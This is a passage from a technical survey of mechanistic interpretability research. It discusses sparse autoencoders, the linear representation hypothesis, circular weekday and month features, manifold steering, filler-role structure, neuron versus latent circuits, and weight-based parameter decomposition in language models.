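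Consistency alone also doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything about the network, since an SAE whose latents were fixed in advance would give the same dictionary every time. Lim and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their evidence, since two latents that are active on the same tokens may still play different causal roles. A direct test would be to replace a latent with its counterpart from another SAE and check whether the language model's output stays the same.

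## Whether concepts are stored as single directions

An SAE describes every activation as a sum of single directions. Training SAEs repeatedly can show whether the same directions reappear, but not whether the network's concepts are single directions. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues traced to a reproducible subspace could be arbitrary directions within concepts that span several dimensions.

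SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a network stores some concepts as directions in activation space. In the strong form, it stores all of them as directions, and an activation a is approximately their sum:

a ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction of length one for one concept, and each s is that concept's strength in the current input. If the directions hardly overlap, a researcher can read a concept's strength from the projection v · a (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and change it by adding a multiple of v to the activation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the strong form into two claims: every concept occupies one dimension, and each activation is a sum of a few concepts. Evidence that some concepts occupy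 more than one dimension therefore doesn't necessarily count against the second claim.

### What probes and steering support

Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Researchers have used linear probes to read from language models whether a statement is true, where a place is and when a person was born. They have also steered models by adding or subtracting a single direction in the residual stream, which can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request.

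Joshi and colleagues use refusal to explain what probing and steering can each show. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but a different concept encoded in an earlier layer may affect both this layer and the refusal. Successful steering shows that changing the activation along a direction changes refusals on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. Barez and colleagues add that the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found yet, spread over several layers.

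With those limits, probes and steering together are good evidence that some concepts have directions. They are poor tests of the strong form, because each measures how well a single direction works without comparing it with anything larger. A probe can succeed even when one direction is not enough, as with the days of the week.

### Four days after Thursday

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k on a circle of radius one at an angle of 2πk/7, which puts neighbouring days about 51.4 degrees apart. To move forward n days, rotate the point (x, y) by the angle φ = 2πn/7:

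x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Thursday is day 3, at (−0.90, 0.43). "Four days after Thursday" is a rotation by four steps, or 205.7 degrees, which takes the point from 3 to 7. Seven steps are a full turn, so the result is (1, 0), or Monday. A network that stored the weekday along a single line would also get from 3 to 7, but there is no day 7, so it would need a separate step to subtract 7. The line would also put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

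Suppose someone trains a probe for "it is Monday" on the circle. Projecting the seven points onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday every time, but the probe's reading doesn't measure the strength of a Monday feature. A Tuesday activation 1.6 times as long as usual would also read about 1 and be classified as Monday.

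Engels and colleagues found such circles in real models. They first defined which features need several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might be. Otherwise it is irreducible. The weekday circle can't be split into independent parts, because knowing a point's x coordinate narrows down its y coordinate however one rotates the axes.

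To search for irreducible features, they grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions about weekdays, such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this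 changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They concluded that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday sums right, about as many as guessing would give. So a model can have a circle and still be unable to do the arithmetic the circle seems suited to.

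*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models represent the months in a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models. A model could therefore acquire the circle by learning which words appear together, without ever doing arithmetic with months.

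### The circle and the sum

Moving a point on the circle changes the day the model starts from, which would change the answer whatever method the model uses to add. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B does the addition and found that the model adds the numbers rather than rotating the calendar circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 into February.

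The evidence came from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues located the subspace that carries the result of the addition at layer 18. When they copied its contents from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the months question into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. The model's intermediate result also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum was present in 63 per cent of trials. At the position where the model gives its answer, probes for the circle did not work reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was over.

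The addition does use circles, but with the periods used for ordinary decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle with period 10, 4 and 14 sit at the same point, while on a circle with period 20 they sit at opposite points. 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, with separate groups of neurons for different periods. Describing this mechanism therefore requires individual neurons as well as two-dimensional features.

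Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers to calendar questions by steering these decimal circles, but only after amplifying them tenfold, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism. A later experiment supports the account. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned the same kind of model to do better at month arithmetic, and the decimal circles became sharper while circles with other periods did not.

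These results count against the claim that the weekday circle is the unit of computation, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, though Mistral 7B might work differently. They don't count against the circle as a way of storing which day or month the question mentions. They also show the risk of inferring an operation from a shape. The rotation from 3 to 7 is mathematically correct and a natural guess about how the model works, but the model has another way to reach Monday.

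### How an SAE cuts up a circle

An SAE can reconstruct every point on a circle without its latents showing that the points form a circle. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, three latents 120 degrees apart, like the arrows in the toy model of superposition, could reconstruct any point on it. But the penalty on activity favours more specific latents, so training tends to produce seven, one for each day.

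All seven latents would have excellent labels, but no label would show that the days form a cycle. If a model did add days by rotation, a circuit made of these latents would have to describe the rule as 7 × 7 = 49 separate facts, such as "Thursday and four give Monday". Only the angles between the latents' directions would show the cycle. The cosine is 0.62 for adjacent days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

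Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for several concepts that vary along a curve or surface, including colour, temperature and age. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many latents it took to rebuild each shape. It took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, although a small fixed group, active everywhere on the shape, could in principle have done it. Most latents covered a small part of the shape and overlapped with others, much as broadly tuned motor neurons cover the possible directions of a reach. When the concept was calendar years, some latents were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others followed the decade.

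*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for how deeply brackets are nested. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, more than two-thirds of the most relevant latents were selective, including one that detected depth zero and others that were most active at particular depths. The pattern was weaker for indentation.

Recovering the shapes requires knowing which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but two latents on the same curve may be almost perpendicular, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. Bhalla and colleagues had more success using statistics on which latents are active together and which exclude each other. This method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, about imprecise measurements in scientific writing. They call it a workaround, because latents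 that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. They would prefer tools that treat geometric objects, rather than single directions, as the basic units of interpretability.

### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line should fail predictably. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from any day, while the arc passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

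In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations along a curve with moving them along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer near the end of the network, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps. The model's preferred answer moved through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, where words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any one day.

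They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering. Lower scores are better:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a comparable failure in a model that predicts numbers drawn from a bell curve. Steering the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made its predictions too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve in the model's activations kept the spread about right.

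However, a smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model around the weekday ring in layer 2, so that most of the network would still process the result. The output changed in steps, with small movements having little effect near a day and a large effect between days.

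Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days might hold times of day, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that time-of-day phrases shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When the model had to predict the hour of a train, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mainly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, so it did not fill the gaps either.

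So the weekday ring seems to consist of seven separate states in calendar order. Representing it with seven latents therefore loses the order of the days, but no meaningful positions between them. Weekdays are a special case, because concepts such as age and colour do have meaningful intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues did not test such concepts.

### Size instead of direction

A curve in a plane still gives each concept its own region of activation space, but in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues described a code that does not. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one item at a time and keeping a running state. The smallest networks marked an item's position by the size of its contribution to the state instead of by a direction.

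Decimal notation works in a similar way. Suppose a network stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. All three digits lie along the same line, at different scales. Reading the 7 requires identifying the 4, subtracting it and multiplying the remainder by ten. No fixed projection yields the second digit, because projecting a single number only rescales it. To confirm that the networks worked like this, Csordás and colleagues learned the scaling factor for each position and used it to replace individual items in the stored sequence.

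Larger networks trained on the same task did learn linear codes, so networks may use the layered code only when they lack the capacity for a linear one. The layered code refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which are larger, have a different architecture and learn far more than one task.

### Smith's argument

Also in 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published an essay arguing that what he called the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but he objected to the broader claim that features are the atoms of a network, and that a complete list of features and their connections would explain everything the network does.

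He objected that a system can behave according to a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer remarks that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and useful for predicting the program's moves. But no line of the program contains this policy, which results from many calculations about particular positions. A complete list of what the program explicitly represents would therefore not include the policy.

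If language models are like this, a larger dictionary will not help researchers find the missing item. They might even find a direction that predicts early queen moves because the positions where those moves occur have other things in common, and mistake it for the policy.

A defender can reply that features and circuits still explain the chess program, since its policy follows from how it scores positions. That seems right, so Smith's argument does less damage to the use of features in explanations than to the expectation that each behaviour has its own feature. That expectation matters in practice, for example to anyone who hopes to find a single latent for deception. Smith's argument also shows only that a behaviour can lack its own feature, and experiments are needed to find out how much of a real model's behaviour is like this.

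### Fillers and roles

If the activation for a sentence were just the sum of one direction per word, it would not record word order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would produce the same activation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026 by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, proposes that networks solve this by combining a vector for each item, called a filler, with a vector for its position, called a role. The network's representation behaves as if it multiplied each filler by its role and added up the products.

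Take dog = (1, 2) and cat = (3, 1) as fillers, and subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1) as roles. To multiply a filler by a role, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a small table with a row for each entry of the filler:

- dog as subject: (1, 1) and (2, 2)
- cat as object: (3, −3) and (1, −1)
- the sum, for "dog chases cat": (4, −2) and (3, 1)

With the roles exchanged, the sum has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two sentences now differ. This example leaves out the verb. We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its sum by the subject's role, adding the entries and dividing by 2. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for dog.

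McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by replacing a network's representation with one built from this kind of equation. They began with small networks of four architectures, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten networks for each combination of architecture and task. For each network, they fitted filler and role vectors to imitate its internal representation, then fed the imitation to the part of the network that produces the output. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, on average 97.3 per cent of outputs were completely correct in the worst of the twelve combinations, and more than 99 per cent were in each of the others.

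The choice of roles mattered. Giving every letter the same role, which reduces the equation to a plain sum, worked badly in all twelve combinations. It worked well only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than roles based on its position, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles, so the good results do not come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

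The approach also worked in seven large language models, and a detailed study of one of them found that it worked for arithmetic, logic, code and language. The experimenters could edit the model's representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. An equation fitted only to sentences in which "scientist" was not the subject also worked for sentences in which it was.

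This success with new combinations is the main evidence against a simpler account, in which the network has an unrelated direction for each pair, such as "dog as subject". With 300 nouns and five positions, that account requires 1,500 directions, whereas the product requires 305 vectors. But both accounts give the same sum, because "dog as subject" is a fixed vector in each, so the strong form's formula holds exactly if the pairs are treated as concepts. Someone using an SAE could therefore find the pairs and label them correctly without noticing that they share parts.

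McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that although a good fit shows that the equation captures what the network represents, the equation may contain distinctions that the network lacks. They studied the structure of the finished representation, not how it forms, so they do not claim that the network performs these multiplications.

### What is left of the hypothesis

Engels and colleagues do not think that their circles refute the whole hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. They therefore propose to keep the sum and let each feature have more than one dimension:

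a ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each V is a matrix whose few columns span one feature's subspace, and each f lists the feature's coordinates in that subspace. For the days of the week, V has two columns and f is (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day k. If every V has a single column, the formula reduces to the original one. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar formula in which each f must lie on a particular curve or surface, like the manifolds that neuroscientists describe in brain recordings. This refines the concept of a feature, and a single latent becomes one piece of a feature.

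Without further conditions, this formula fits any activation, because the whole activation space can be treated as a single subspace and the activation as coordinates in it. Engels and colleagues narrow it by requiring that each feature have few dimensions, that only a few features be active at once, that their subspaces hardly overlap, and that no feature be reducible. The older formula was not much stricter in practice, because an SAE can always give each of a concept's values its own direction, as it does with the seven days of the week.

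These conditions make the hypothesis falsifiable. It fails for the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, where items in different positions share the same directions and differ only in scale. It would also have failed on ordinary text if the words before "Monday" had rotated or distorted the weekday ring instead of adding something to it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of web page excerpts, swapping the final weekday for each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement alone, which supports the claim about sums for weekdays. Subtracting the common shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

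The formula doesn't specify what shape a feature has, and studies have found several. Federico Tiblias and colleagues compared candidate shapes for concepts to do with time and found circles, lines and clusters. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) fitted several shapes to the numbers models handle during arithmetic. Of 1,457 comparisons, 1,208 favoured a ribbon, which combines a circle with a straight trend, 230 favoured a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and only four favoured a plain circle. If any of these outcomes would have counted as support for "a feature with several dimensions", that description alone predicted very little. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts more, because it derives a shape from the statistics of text before anyone looks inside the model.

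Whether numbers are an exception to the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether "concept" means the number itself or its coordinates. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that a network's concepts are linearly decodable, and treats numbers as an exception. But Feucht and colleagues used linear probes to read a number's coordinates, its sine and cosine, on each of its circles.

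Nobody knows how many features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found only a handful that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their search, which scored features two dimensions at a time, had missed others. Bhalla and colleagues found curves easily, but mostly by choosing concepts that vary continuously. If most concepts are more like "this text is Korean" than like a date or a colour, a catalogue of single directions needs a limited number of corrections. Otherwise, many of its entries describe only part of a concept, and their labels don't show which concept they belong to.

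## Circuits built from neurons, features and larger components

A circuit describes how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour, which even an accurate catalogue of directions leaves out. Researchers can build circuits from any kind of part, so they can compare units by building circuits for the same task from neurons, latents and whole attention heads.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

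The parts of a circuit are its nodes, and the influences between them are its edges. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, often by fixing each outside node at its average activation, and check whether the model can still do the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a standard test of subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so its score m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They judged each circuit by two measures:

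faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the average score when only the circuit is intact, m(rest) is the score when only the circuit is ablated, and m(nothing) is the score when every node is ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the metric's name, a completeness of 0.

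Both measures are needed because of self-repair. If either of two heads can do a job, a circuit containing only the first may be perfectly faithful. But the model will do just as well without that circuit, so its completeness score will be close to 1, the worst result.

The direct way to find a circuit is to change one node at a time and rerun the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead:

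attribution = (v − v′) × slope

The node's activation is v on the original sentence and v′ on a counterfactual one, such as "The parent". The slope is how fast the score changes with the node's activation, and a single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all nodes. The circuit consists of the nodes with the highest attributions.

This estimate can be badly wrong when the effect is nonlinear. Suppose a node adds nothing to the score until its activation passes 1, and then adds one point for each further unit. If v′ is 0 and v is 3, the true effect is 2. The attribution is 3 if we use the slope at 3, which is 1, and 0 if we use the slope at 0, which is 0. The integrated gradients method averages the slope over several steps between the two activations. With ten steps, seven of the slopes are 1 and the others are 0, so the attribution is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

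### The return of the neuron

Most recent work on fine-grained circuits has used latents because researchers believed that circuits of neurons would be too large and too hard to read. The earlier comparison on the subject–verb benchmark seemed to confirm this, but Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and latents with two changes.

The first was to measure neurons in the right place. An MLP computes a list of hidden activations h, one for each neuron, and then multiplies the list by a matrix, called the down-projection, to produce its output:

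output = W h

The hidden activations have a privileged basis, which gives some reason to expect features to align with single neurons. The down-projection then mixes these activations, and its output has no privileged basis. The earlier comparison nevertheless treated the output's coordinates as neurons.

The size of a circuit depends heavily on whether it is built from hidden activations or outputs. Suppose one neuron produces the whole effect, and the down-projection writes its activation equally to four coordinates, as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Preserving that effect takes one node in a circuit built from hidden activations but four in one built from outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that switching from outputs to hidden activations made circuits about a hundred times smaller.

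The second change was a better attribution method, RelP. It treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, so one backward pass is enough. It also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two activations together. If the activations are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each by its slope gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 12. These changes to the model apply only when choosing the nodes, and the final test uses the original model.

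With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, about the same as SAE latents. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two nodes. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients had used ten. Neurons also performed well when the researchers chose them without counterfactual sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were competitive with latent circuits.

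This weakens the claim that features superseded neurons, since part of the evidence for it came from measuring the wrong numbers. It shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of them has one meaning. The most influential neuron in one of the agreement circuits responds positively to the English "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The neurons' automatic labels are also still unreliable. Another neuron's label is about the Portuguese word "podem", but when the researchers examined its strongest examples, they found that its negative activations often marked plural subjects in English.

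### What circuits of latents leave out

Researchers who build circuits from latents often use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder is trained similarly, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found separate groups of latents for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

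The replacement is never exact. With an SAE, for example, the true activation is the reconstruction plus an error term e:

a = â + e

Researchers can add the error term e back so that the model behaves as before, but e carries information that no latent describes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this remainder on their prompts for Gemma 2 2B. It ranged from 6 per cent of the variance after the first layer to 53 per cent in a late one. Arora and colleagues let their SAE circuits include error terms as nodes. This gave the SAEs an advantage over neurons, whose circuits have no error terms, because a single error node can carry a lot of information.

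Circuits of cross-layer transcoder latents have other gaps. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these circuits don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. They add that the general connection strengths between latents are noisy, so researchers have to trace a new circuit for each prompt to get a clean picture.

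Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study with neurons in a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, which fell into the same six groups Lindsey's team had reported. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

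The match between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to look for. The interventions are better evidence because they could have failed, as they did for the group labelled "state". With the remaining 234 neurons, the circuit is small for a language model but still too large for a person to read easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

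### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

A circuit can be faithful and still explain a task poorly. It might include different nodes for each example, or the same nodes might appear in the circuits for all the other tasks. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

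For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attributions as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. If three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}, the task's circuit is {a, b}, and reuse is the average of 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4, or 42 per cent.

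They measured specificity as the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They did this with two attribution methods, RelP and a version of integrated gradients called EAP-IG.

| Measure | Method | Attention heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
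| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components therefore recur but reveal little about any particular task, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but barely recur. Some of this contrast arises because there are so few components to choose from. If the whole model were the only node, it would recur in every example and be specific to no task. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so an example's circuit has about 24 nodes. Under EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these were typically MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. High reuse in this model therefore mostly means that it relies on nearly all of its MLP blocks all the time.

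The circuits of the Llama and Qwen models contain more attention heads, but they also overlap heavily between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the start of the text, regardless of content. Li and Subramani show that shared components don't imply that two tasks use the same algorithm, since even addition and science questions share many. Earlier studies had treated such overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm.

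The low reuse of neurons can be consistent with the finding that 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement. The agreement test uses sentences built from fixed templates, which vary far less than the questions in a science exam. Arora and colleagues also averaged attributions over many of these sentences, and a neuron can score well on average without being in the top 10 per cent for most individual examples.

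The choice of attribution method mattered too. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared on average 23 per cent of their combined components and 16 per cent of their combined neurons. By the same measure, the component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Yet ablating either method's neuron circuits lowered accuracy about equally, by roughly half the model's normal accuracy more than removing random neurons did. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore pass the same causal test, so it is misleading to speak of "the" neuron circuit for a task.

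Li and Subramani also tried SAE latents, though only in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and had slightly higher reuse, averaging 17 per cent compared with 9 per cent. Most of that difference came from addition. Larger dictionaries did not help on the three tasks tested.

Circuits of latents were about ten times smaller than circuits of neurons, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons, which seems to conflict with the finding that neurons are just as sparse. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set the size. For each example, they took the top 10 per cent of all the neurons, which numbered about 24,000. For latents, they took the top 10 per cent of only those whose activity differed between the original and counterfactual prompts, which numbered about 1,100 to 3,100. They didn't look for the smallest circuit of each kind that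 could perform the task, whereas Arora and colleagues in effect did.

Results on the indirect-object task may explain why fine-grained parts seldom recur. Ablating the 256 latents that most examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents selecting the name vary by example. If so, a model could follow the same procedure each time but use different latents for "Anna" and "Tom".

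### The same procedure in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give evidence that a model can keep carrying out the same procedure after the components that perform it change. They found circuits made of attention heads and MLPs in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They could do this at many stages of training because Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens.

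Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another specialised in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and lost this role late in training, just as a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

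To find out whether the procedure had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model solves the indirect-object task. First, some heads detect the repeated name and pass their output to a second group, which steers the name movers away from that name. The name movers then copy the other name, while "copy suppression" heads suppress the repeated one. At each stage of training, the researchers identified the heads then playing each role and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. It did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles, and it was also high in the larger models.

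This test is fairly demanding because it specifies which group of heads has to influence which, so a model that had switched to another method should have scored badly. But with a score of 50 per cent, a second method could still be working alongside the first. The procedure also varied between models. The 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger models used, and copy suppression heads helped in Pythia but worked against the correct name in GPT-2.

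The models also shared an architecture and training data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models, which limits how many solutions are possible. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* warns that harder tasks may behave differently. There is also a little evidence of consistency across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in every seed of a very small Pythia model.

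For the indirect-object task, the most stable unit is a role, such as "copies the name that hasn't been repeated". A description of the roles would have stayed broadly correct during training, even as the heads filling them changed. Researchers still need to study heads or smaller parts to find out what currently fills each role.

### Units in the weights

Neurons, latents and heads all describe a network by its activity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the argument for looking elsewhere: if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to search for them. This is parameter decomposition, the approach Sharkey favours, and he is one of the researchers who have now applied it to a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix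 W into simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. A further term makes up any difference from the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had introduced such pieces because every part in an earlier method was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory.

Training favours using few pieces on each input. It also requires that the unused pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The requirement covers every combination because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and a test that only removed them together would count both as unused. The stricter test counts both as in use, because removing just one changes the logit by 5. There are too many combinations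 to try them all, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces. About 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Most of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of input. In the attention layers, a single piece typically spanned several heads, which is evidence against treating the head as a unit of computation, although it is an obvious unit of architecture. The researchers could also change how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

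The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces that counted as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. That is not obviously worse than SAEs, since replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave a figure of 10 per cent, though the two models may not be comparable. The requirement about combinations was also only partly met. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's text was not entirely nonsensical, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original ones.

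When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders to preserve the model's predictions equally well. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives. But the transcoders did well mainly on the measure they had been trained for, while the decomposition performed better on other measures.

Moving to the weights does not remove the element of choice either. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions. The simplest example is a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. One way to split its weights is into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. Another is into a piece that handles what the two numbers have in common and a piece that handles how they differ:

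- common part: (x, y) becomes ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2)
- difference: (x, y) becomes ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2)

Both pairs add up to the original layer. The second pair is better if the two numbers are always equal or opposite, because each input then needs only one piece, while the first is better if only one number is active at a time. The weights alone don't determine which pair is better, so the paper also fits its pieces to the network's activations, and applies this approach to a model with 8 billion parameters.

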